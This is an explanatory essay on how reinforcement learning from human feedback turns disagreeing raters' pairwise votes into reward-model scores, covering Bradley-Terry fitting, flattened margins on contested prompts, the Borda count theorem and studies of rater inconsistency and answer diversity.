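# Rater disagreement, flattened rewards and uneven training pressure in reinforcement learning from human feedback

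## How raters' votes become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Developers ask people, known as raters or labelers, to compare responses to the same prompt. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Two early landmarks are *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The method is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

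Raters often disagree, but the reward model gives each response a single score for all of them. If half the raters prefer one answer and half prefer the other, their votes should roughly cancel, the two answers should get nearly equal scores, and training should favor neither by much. If so, RLHF shapes a model more strongly where raters agree than where they disagree. This argument is plausible, but it holds only if every step does.

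### Two prompts

One prompt might ask whether the United States should cut immigration, and another might include a short program that crashes and ask for a fix.

The immigration question is a contested prompt, meaning that raters split over which response is better because their values or tastes differ. In June 2026, Gallup (2026) asked American adults whether immigration should be "kept at its present level, increased or decreased". Of those polled, 35% chose the present level, 31% an increase and 29% a decrease. Suppose one response argues for raising immigration and another for cutting it, and raters vote as they would in the poll. If we leave out everyone who wants no change or has no opinion, about 52% would pick the response that favors raising it. That 52% is the pooled win probability, the share of all raters who prefer one response to the other.

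The broken program is a consensus prompt, on which nearly all raters prefer the same response. Say 95% choose the answer that makes the program run, and the other 5% misread something or click carelessly. (Developers may not need raters here at all. Lambert describes preference data that a program builds by checking which answers are correct. The example keeps human votes so that the two prompts stay comparable.)

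Most real comparisons seem to fall between the immigration pair, on which two raters picked at random would agree about 50% of the time, and the code pair, on which they would agree about 90% of the time. The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, on a broad mix of prompts that only occasionally touched on controversial subjects. Other datasets deliberately include more controversy. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people and steered many of the conversations toward values and disputed questions, such as whether abortion is wrong.

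### From votes to scores

Before raters vote, developers usually train the model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then sample several responses to the same prompt for raters to compare. The responses differ because the model assigns a probability to every possible response, and each sample is a random draw. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

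The votes used in training often leave out how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. Some interfaces let people mark a response as much better or only slightly better, and some allow ties, but Lambert reports that developers have often reduced even an eight-point scale to a winner and a loser before training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also lists as a weakness that pairwise choices may hide the intensity of a preference. In a pairwise choice, someone who finds the case for cutting immigration outrageous casts the same vote as someone who only finds it a little clumsy.

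The usual bridge from votes to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 for things like ranking sports teams from match results. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to one prompt. The model sets

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that A wins, a margin of 1 to 73% and a margin of 3 to 95%. The margin is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so a 52% win probability corresponds to a margin of 0.08 and a 95% win probability to a margin of 2.94, about 37 times as large.

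Training finds such scores by minimizing a loss. Each comparison adds −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is close to zero when the winner already scores much higher and grows as the loser's score rises above the winner's. Each vote therefore pushes the margin toward its winner, and pushes harder when the current scores gave that vote a lower probability. With 100 votes on the immigration pair, the pushes balance at a margin of 0.08, where 52 votes push one way with a strength of 0.48 each and 48 push the other way with a strength of 0.52 each.

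In the Bradley-Terry model, as described in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), every response has one true utility, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases toward two responses is a random draw from a logistic distribution. Disagreement is therefore noise around a scale that all raters share. That is a reasonable description of a careless click on the code prompt, but a poor one of a committed restrictionist's vote, because that rater would vote the same way tomorrow.

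*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Its leading example is the rater's identity. The reward model receives only a prompt and a response, so its scores have to average over the raters somehow. The paper proves that, in an idealized setting, the resulting ranking matches an old voting rule called the Borda count. If 52 raters firmly prefer one response and 48 firmly prefer the other, they produce the same votes as 100 raters with hardly any preference, and the fitted margin between the two responses is also the same.

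This arithmetic needs many votes on the same pair, but Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset compares each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. The reward model may be fitted to a single vote on any given pair of immigration answers. Its margin for that pair then comes from generalizing across votes on similar prompts, and the formula doesn't guarantee that this margin will match the split in the population.

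### From scores to a changed model

The last stage involves no raters. The training algorithm takes a prompt, samples responses from the current version of the model, gets a score for each from the reward model, and makes the better-scoring responses more probable and the others less so. Then it samples again from the updated model. The objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to maximize

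E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the current model π, and π_ref is the model that RLHF started from, normally the SFT model. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses the current model produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. The divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty π can collapse into giving one high-scoring answer repeatedly.

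The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β allows more movement. Notation differs between papers, however. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write the weight as 1/β, so a larger β allows more movement.

Under this objective, only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect what the model learns. If every possible answer to the immigration question scored 10 points higher, the expected reward on that prompt would rise by 10 whatever the model did, and no answer would gain an advantage over another. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. OpenAI's team used this freedom with InstructGPT, shifting all the scores so that the labelers' own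 example answers averaged zero. A high average score on immigration prompts is therefore no indication of how strongly training favors some answers to them over others.

Reward variance, the variance of the reward over responses sampled from the current model for one prompt, is more informative. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses. If the model gives each of the two immigration answers half the time, a margin of 0.08 makes the variance 0.0016. With the same even odds, the code prompt's margin of 2.94 makes it about 2.2, more than a thousand times as large. A reward is flat when it gives nearly the same score to every response the model is likely to produce, and the reward on the immigration prompt is close to flat.

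Variance depends on both the raters and the model. Once the model repairs the program 99 times out of 100, the variance on the code prompt drops to about 0.09, even though the raters' opinions have not changed. Agreement among raters produces a strong signal only while the model still gives both good and bad answers.

A small margin can still produce a large change if training runs all the way to the objective's known optimum. There, the odds between two responses equal their starting odds multiplied by e^(margin/β). From an even start with β = 1, the immigration answers would end at 52 to 48, exactly the raters' own split. With β = 0.1 they would end at about 69 to 31, and with β = 0.01 the slightly more popular answer would take over almost completely. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that even a small gap can shift a lot of probability when the penalty is weak. The argument that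 small margins have weak effects therefore has to rest on how fast training moves and when developers stop it.

### The argument in four premises

Training pressure, in what follows, is the size of the expected update that a prompt's rewards give the model, and a stance is whether a response supports, opposes or stays neutral on the matter the prompt raises. The argument then runs:

1. On contested prompts, people's values split raters nearly evenly.
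2. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes turns a near-even split into a small reward margin.
3. Small reward margins give weak training pressure.
4. RLHF therefore changes behavior mostly on consensus prompts, and leaves the model's stance on contested ones roughly where it was.

The fourth assumes that how training changes a model's answers to a prompt depends on the pressure from that prompt, so it doesn't follow from the other three alone. Any of the four can fail while the others hold.

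The even split depends on which responses raters compare and on the year. Gallup's June figures suggest that a vote between "cut immigration" and "don't cut it" would go about 31 to 69, a margin ten times as large. In June 2024, 55% of Americans wanted a decrease and 16% an increase, so a vote between raising and cutting immigration would have gone 77 to 23 against raising it. That spike in support for a decrease has since receded, according to Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*. Raters may also never see opposing answers together. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60–80% of four-response sets sampled from 21 language models contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none stressing economic and physical security, though many people preferred such answers when offered them. If every sampled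 answer takes the same position on immigration, raters will be voting on length or tone.

Information about how closely raters were split can be lost before a reward model is fitted. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems replace the individual votes on a pair with the majority's choice, so 52 votes out of 100 count the same as 100. Keeping every vote may not make the model's scores reflect the split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models on majority choices and on individual votes, and found with both methods that the score gaps on disputed pairs resembled those on agreed ones.

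Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes the objective flat and training slow, which supports the argued link between margins and pressure. But with a weak KL penalty and a long enough run, a small preference could still change the model a lot. Some algorithms also divide each prompt's rewards by their spread, which removes much of the difference in size between the two examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes current practice as repeatedly updating the preference data and the reward model, so small pushes in one direction could add up over several rounds.

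Training pressure on one topic can also affect answers on another, because the same parameters produce the model's answers about immigration and about code. If raters reward caution or a certain helpful tone on every topic, training on thousands of uncontroversial prompts could change how the model talks about immigration, even without any pressure from the immigration votes. A stance may survive RLHF unchanged because the reward is flat, or because SFT had already made the model's answers so uniform that there were few differences for the reward to act on.

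## What an even split among raters can mean

The argument's first premise is that raters split nearly evenly on contested prompts because their values differ. But a developer sees only the votes, which can also split evenly for reasons unrelated to values. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the immigration question and each answer gets 50 votes. Perhaps half the raters want more immigration, half want less, and all of them would vote the same way next week. Perhaps hardly any of them care, and they picked an answer only because the interface required one. They may have skimmed the answers, or their standards may change from day to day. Or the two answers may give the same overview in slightly different words, so even raters with strong views on immigration have no reason to prefer one.

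Whether a small reward margin is a problem depends on why the raters split. If the two answers are practically the same, a margin near zero is correct and harmless. If the raters fell into two camps, the same margin averages over people who would each report a large difference. If the raters were careless, more careful ones might have agreed, in which case the prompt isn't contested.

The explanations can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into features of the data, the task and the annotator, and notes that ambiguous wording can lead people with different identities to read the same text in systematically different ways.

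### What forced choices leave out

No quantity of ordinary votes can settle which explanation is right, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026). In their model, every rater has a stable type, which covers anything lasting about the person, from political values to a liking for short answers. Shown a pair, the rater privately prefers response A (+1), prefers response B (−1) or has no strict preference (0). Chance plays a part too, so the same rater may respond differently on another occasion. Three numbers then describe the pair:

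- μ is the average private response over all raters, from −1 if everyone prefers B to +1 if everyone prefers A.
- τ is the variance, across raters, of each rater's own average response. It measures the disagreement that would persist if everyone voted again.
- α is the share of responses that express no strict preference.

When an interface forces raters to choose, the model assumes that each 0 becomes a vote for either answer with equal probability. The probability of a vote for A is then (1 + μ)/2. This depends only on μ, so the votes give no information about τ or α beyond the limits that μ sets on them. An even split means μ = 0, which is consistent with raters who waver at random (τ = 0, α = 0), two camps with fixed, opposite preferences (τ = 1, α = 0), or raters with no preference (τ = 0, α = 1). The value of α is high both when raters are indifferent and when the answers are nearly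 identical, because it measures only how often raters have no preference.

The theorem shows that a given μ is compatible with exactly those combinations of α and τ in which α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². The 52% vote on the immigration pair makes μ equal to 0.04, so α could be anything from 0 to 0.96, and τ anything from 0 to almost 1. On the code prompt, where 95% of raters agree, μ is 0.9, so α is at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19. The closer a vote is to an even split, the less we can infer from it about why raters disagree.

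More votes would make the estimate of μ more precise but would give no information about the other two quantities. If two populations have the same μ, any test that tries to tell them apart using only these votes must be wrong at least half the time on one of them. It is also optimistic to assume that raters without a preference choose as if by a fair coin. If they tend to click the first answer or the longer one, even μ no longer reliably measures which response people prefer.

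### Questions that would separate the causes

A developer could learn more by asking raters different questions. In pure form, the four causes would produce these results:

| Cause of the 50/50 vote | Forced choice | Same rater asked again | Tie option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 50/50 | Same choice | Few ties |
| Indifferent raters | 50/50 | Same choice half the time | Mostly ties |
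| Careless or inconsistent rating | 50/50 | Same choice half the time | Few ties |
| Answers that hardly differ | 50/50 | Same choice half the time | Mostly ties |

Researchers can measure τ by asking raters about the same pair twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier vote, equals τ/2. Two raters picked at random disagree about half the time on the immigration pair. If a rater who sees the pair again switches sides 5% of the time, τ is 0.9 and the camps are real. If raters switch half the time, τ is zero. The calculation assumes that a rater's two votes are independent once the rater's type is fixed, so if raters remember their earlier vote and repeat it for consistency, the estimate of τ will be too high.

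The share of raters who choose a tie or "no preference" option measures α directly. Determining all three numbers requires both repeats and ties. In simulations with 512 ordinary votes per pair, a rule that used only those votes performed near chance when deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalize the answers or ask raters for more information. It became reliable for all three choices only when it also had data from both repeats and ties.

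Ties are also ambiguous. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined votes from sites where people compare two models' answers, and found that ties were about a third more likely on very easy questions, and on highly objective ones, than on the rest. In many of those ties, both answers may have been right. To tell whether the raters were indifferent or the answers were too similar to distinguish, a developer would have to read the answers, or show the same raters two answers that take opposite sides and see whether they prefer one.

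If a dataset records who cast each vote, it can also reveal groups with opposing views without repeating any question, because people who disagree about immigration may also disagree about policing or religion. Votes without identities can also fail to show which answer benefits people more on average. Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain why in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* Suppose 70% of raters get a small benefit from A and pick it 73% of the time, while the other 30% lose three times as much from it and pick it 5% of the time. A wins about 53% of single votes, even though people are better off with B on average.

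Repeated comparisons by the same person on the same task can recover the average benefit. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit that the ranking has to detect. Most datasets lack even a few such repeats. One LM Arena dataset from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each across all topics.

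Rankings of three or more answers are another way to find hidden groups. Suppose raters compare answers in favor of raising immigration, keeping it level and cutting it. If half rank them raise, keep, cut and the other half rank them cut, keep, raise, every pair of answers splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone ranked at random. The full rankings would differ, though, because the two camps produce only two of the six possible orders, both with "keep" in the middle, while random ranking produces all six. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues more generally that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater and that three-way preferences can. InstructGPT's rankings contained this kind of information, but breaking a ranking into separate pairs discards it.

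### How steady raters are

There is little direct evidence on how often raters repeat their votes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. In the main data, 148 of 821 judgments were ties, which a forced choice would have turned into votes for one answer or the other.

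If raters were only that steady on an evenly split pair, τ would be about 0.36, closer to pure noise than to two fixed camps. People may well be steadier about immigration than about whether a chatbot should mention their job. But the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers on several political issues had little relation to their answers months earlier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) build on that work in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that developers often train on responses that don't reflect a settled preference.

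Their evidence comes from people who rated the same or similar material more than once. PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, includes three pairs of prompts that mean the same thing in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

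Inconsistent annotators also tended to see less harm. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the others, and filtering out the highly inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, so averaging does not remove it. That seems right for this dataset, though part of the gap could be a ceiling effect, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will have a high average and little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering makes a better reward model.

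Carelessness explains some of this, but probably not all. The inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits predicted almost none of them. In the PRISM conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They put 57% down to the absence of any real preference. One annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 32%, people seemed to have worked out a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who might have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Exchanges that touched on values mostly produced this improvised sort of judgment. (The percentages describe only cases already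 known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common inconsistency is.)

### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The team called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

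Diverging is a much looser condition than splitting evenly. Even if 95% of people prefer one response, a panel of four will include at least one dissenter about 19% of the time, before any allowance for slight preferences. The 39% therefore probably includes many pairs on which a larger panel would have clearly favored one response.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why raters disagreed. They drew up ten categories, then tested them on 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

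| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Model capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. When two models were asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one wrote 356 words and the other 53, and raters disagreed about which response was better. Format and underspecified requests were also common sources. A user who types "Pretend you are a postgresql server" might want a description of a database or a command prompt, and raters who guess differently will vote differently, even if each rater is consistent and they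 all agree on values.

Raters in other datasets also disagree, even on choices that rarely depend on political values, such as which of two summaries of a Reddit post is better. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the five most active annotators in a dataset of such summaries. The annotators disagreed on 49% of the pairs, and on 27% of pairs at least 30% of them went against the majority.

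Disagreements over safety and refusals are less common, but how common depends heavily on which prompts a dataset contains. They hardly appear in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmful requests, and about a fifth of MultiPref's diverging pairs consist of two refusals. In one example, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologized and corrected the assumption. Both responses pushed back on the user's view, and raters split over which way of doing so was better.

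None of the ten categories is a plain conflict between political or moral positions, so for ordinary preference data, the first premise describes differences of taste better than differences of politics. A small margin between a long answer and a short one might leave a model's verbosity unchanged, but we couldn't infer anything from that margin about the model's stance on immigration.

Filtering also removes some disagreement before training. HelpSteer2's original public release left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone training a reward model on that version would be missing many of the pairs that the argument is about.

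### Opposing answers that raters never see

Politics may be missing from these categories because people mostly agree about values when they use a chatbot, or because the answers they compare give them no chance to disagree. The Community Alignment study supports the second explanation. For that study, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that wrote *Diverging Preferences*) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

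The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and showed each person 20 of them. Every prompt came with four responses in the local language. The researchers prepared two that leaned toward opposite values and one that balanced them. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Most prompts tested one of two contrasts that political scientists use to compare societies. One is between traditional values and secular, rational ones. The other is between survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, and self-expression values.

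People's choices varied widely in all five countries. Average scores clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Some of that spread would appear even if everyone chose at random, because each person's score on a contrast averages only a few choices. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that people will pick different values when they can than that each person has a fixed set of values. It also doesn't suggest that people form two sharply separated blocs.

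The models varied far less than the people did. The team collected English answers to the same prompts from 21 leading models, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to classify the values the answers expressed. GPT-4o's labels had matched the researchers' own 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the values being contrasted. Almost every model scored in the region that combines secular-rational and self-expression values, compared with only 41% of the people's scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

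This uniformity is why most sets of four sampled answers leave out traditional or survival values. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, since a model can vary its wording without changing the values it expresses.

The researchers' remedy was to ask one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing four answers independently. The paper calls this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction didn't specify any values, the average share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

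The team then tested whether the change affected what a model could learn. They built three sets of candidate answers to prompts from PRISM: independent samples from one Llama model, negatively correlated samples from the same model, and the original answers from 21 models. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the answer closer to a target value, such as traditional or secular-rational. The team trained two Llama models on these choices with several methods and measured how often their answers after training beat their earlier ones on the target value. The trained models won at close to the chance rate with independently sampled candidates and roughly 70–90% of the time with negatively correlated ones. Training on the negatively correlated samples from one model also worked better than training on the answers from 21 models.

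The same GPT-4o judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so the win rates don't measure how well people would like the new models. But the simulated rater favored the same target throughout, and training on the ordinary samples still barely changed the models. So a lack of contrast between answers can leave a model's values almost unchanged, even without opposing preferences that cancel out when ratings are pooled.

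The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Unlike PRISM, which has one annotator per prompt, it includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so researchers can see how people split on a single prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. Researchers can use these choices and explanations to check whether people who disagree on one prompt also take opposite sides on others, or whether some of them only wanted a shorter answer.

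## Why pooling votes shrinks reward gaps, and what the Borda count adds

The argument's second premise is that if the raters on the immigration prompt split because their values differ, a reward model fitted to their pooled votes will give opposing answers nearly equal scores. A few lines of calculus prove this for two answers and many votes. With three or more answers, those taking the two opposing stances can score equally while an answer that takes neither stance scores higher.

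### Two answers

Write p for the pooled win probability of answer A over answer B, and m for the reward margin between them. The average loss per vote is

−p · ln σ(m) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−m).

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − p, which is zero only where σ(m) = p. Solving for the margin gives

m = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A 50% vote for A gives a margin of 0, 60% gives 0.41 and 90% gives 2.20. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) notes that this margin is the only one that minimizes the loss, as long as each answer gets some votes. If A gets all the votes, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best.

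The margin also grows faster as support approaches unanimity. One extra percentage point of support adds 0.04 to the margin at 50%, 0.12 at 90% and 0.70 at 98%. Part of the contrast between the immigration prompt and the code prompt therefore comes from this nonlinearity in the formula.

The p in the formula is an average over people. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give each rater a private reward gap between the two answers. The rater picks A with probability σ(gap), and the pooled win probability is the average of these probabilities. If half the raters have a gap of g and the other half have a gap of −g, the average is (σ(g) + σ(−g))/2, which equals 1/2 because σ(−g) = 1 − σ(g). The fitted margin is therefore zero both when g is 0.1 and everyone is nearly indifferent, and when g is 5 and each half picks its preferred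 answer 99% of the time.

Other mixtures of raters lose information in the same way:

| Raters' private gaps | Average gap | Pooled win probability | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half +5, half −5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% +1, 40% −1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.19 |
| 60% +5, 40% −5 | 1 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 60% +50, 40% −50 | 10 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Half +1, half +5 | 3 | 86% | 1.83 |

When 60% of raters favor one side and 40% favor the other, all equally strongly, the margin cannot exceed 0.41. A rater with a gap of 5 already votes for A almost every time, so increasing the gap to 50 barely changes how they vote. In the last row everyone prefers A, but pooling still cuts the margin well below the average gap because some raters prefer A much more strongly than others.

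So the second premise holds in the two-answer case, however strongly the raters feel.

### The Borda theorem

When a prompt has several candidate answers, each answer's single score has to be used in every comparison. A result from voting theory describes the fitted scores in terms of Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the average probability that it beats another candidate answer to the same prompt. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an election rule in the eighteenth century. Under his rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Averaging a candidate's points over voters and dividing by the number of rivals gives its average win probability.

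Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers in order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a shorter proof. Suppose both answers in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution over candidates, and write P(y ≻ z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z. (An answer drawn against itself counts as a tie, or half a win.) At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to every answer's score must be zero. For each answer y, that condition works out to

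average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, and the left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. A fitted reward model therefore matches every answer's average win rate exactly, even if its predictions for particular pairs are wrong.

Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)), which is the predicted win rate of an answer with reward score t. This function is the same for every answer and increases with t. The Borda score of each answer y equals f(r(y)), so one answer has a higher reward score r than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

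Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in this proof to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Those early versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. The modern statement doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to raters who disagree. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues came closest to it.

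The theorem fixes only the order of the scores. Finding the size of the gaps requires solving the equation, and the gaps can differ a lot from those given by the two-answer formula. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard example in which a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters therefore prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Applied to each pair alone, the two-answer formula would give a margin of 0.69. These margins would add up to 2.08 around the loop, but margins around a loop must add up to zero. All three answers have the same Borda score, so their fitted scores tie.

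The reward here is completely flat even though raters don't split evenly on any pair. Such loops can't arise if everyone ranks the answers by distance from their own position on a single scale, such as how much immigration to allow. They are more plausible when answers differ in several ways, for instance in stance, length and tone.

### A tie between stances can still favor hedging

Suppose the immigration prompt has three candidate answers. "Pro" argues for more immigration, "con" argues for less, and "balanced" presents both cases. Forty percent of raters rank them pro, balanced, con, and another 40% rank them con, balanced, pro. The remaining 20% rank balanced first and split evenly on which of the other two comes second.

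Pro and con then split the vote 50/50, so their scores are equal. The balanced answer beats each of them with 60% of the vote, made up of the opposing camp and the 20%, so its score is 0.41 higher than theirs. In this case the scores fit all three pairs exactly.

The pro and con answers earn the same reward, but the balanced answer earns more. If the model starts out giving each of the three answers a third of the time, the known optimum of the RLHF objective gives the balanced answer 43% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with β = 0.1. Training could therefore make the model far more neutral, even though the votes don't favor either stance over the other.

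The preference for the middle comes entirely from the 20%. Without them, the two camps split 50/50 on every pair, and all three answers tie. The balanced answer gains nothing from being everyone's second choice, because when it is compared with either stance, one camp votes for it and the other votes against it. If the 20% instead ranked the balanced answer last, it would trail both stances by 0.41.

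Many voting theorists describe the Borda count as a rule that favors compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that a response can score well by being acceptable against many alternatives, even if more people prefer another response when the two are compared directly. They also report the classic criticism that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the statistics of the loss, alongside deliberate safety tuning, may partly explain why some models feel like "the safe average". This is plausible, but a model could sound cautious for many other reasons, and we can't determine from the theorem how much of the effect comes from pooling.

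In the 40/40/20 example, the balanced answer wins every direct vote, so almost any reasonable rule would rank it first. The Borda count differs more from other rules when it ranks a compromise above an answer that most people prefer.

### The other candidates matter

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colors, which can be adapted to answers about immigration. Three voters rank the answers con, balanced, pro, and the other two rank them balanced, pro, con. A majority ranks con first, so con beats each of the other answers by three votes to two. But balanced wins the Borda count with 7 points, ahead of con with 6 and pro with 2.

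If raters compared only con and balanced, con would lead by 0.41. When pro is included and all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted scores put balanced ahead of con by about 0.31. No voter has changed their opinion of con or balanced, but balanced gains because all five voters prefer it to pro, while only three of the five prefer con to pro. No set of scores can fit all three votes at once, so the fit matches the overall win rates at the expense of accuracy on the direct contest between con and balanced.

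Borda scores also depend on how often each answer appears among the candidates. In this example, the Borda score of balanced minus that of con equals half the share of candidates that are pro, minus 0.1, so balanced scores higher than con only if more than a fifth of the candidates are pro. Developers usually sample candidates from the model they are training, so the answers it tended to give before RLHF can determine which of two answers gets the higher reward, even when the raters and their opinions stay the same.

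Language models make this problem worse by producing the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues call such answers approximate clones, and describe a proof by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting is sensitive to them. Adding ten paraphrases of the pro answer can change the scores of the other two, even though the paraphrases add no information about what people want. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving an answer less weight in the loss when many others are similar to it. This keeps the scores stable when a near-copy appears, but someone has to decide how to measure the distance between answers. That decision determines whether two answers with the same conclusion but different reasons count as near-copies.

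Raters could also exploit this dependence. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under the Borda count people may benefit from misreporting their preferences. If con's three supporters claimed to prefer pro to balanced, con would win with 6 points, against 5 for pro and 4 for balanced. They would need to know which answers were competing and roughly how everyone else was voting, so such misreporting is probably a bigger worry for public feedback campaigns than for contractors who see a stream of unrelated prompts.

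### What the theorem assumes

The Borda theorem describes an ideal reward model. It assumes unlimited votes, so that P(y ≻ z) is known for every pair, which no real dataset comes close to providing.

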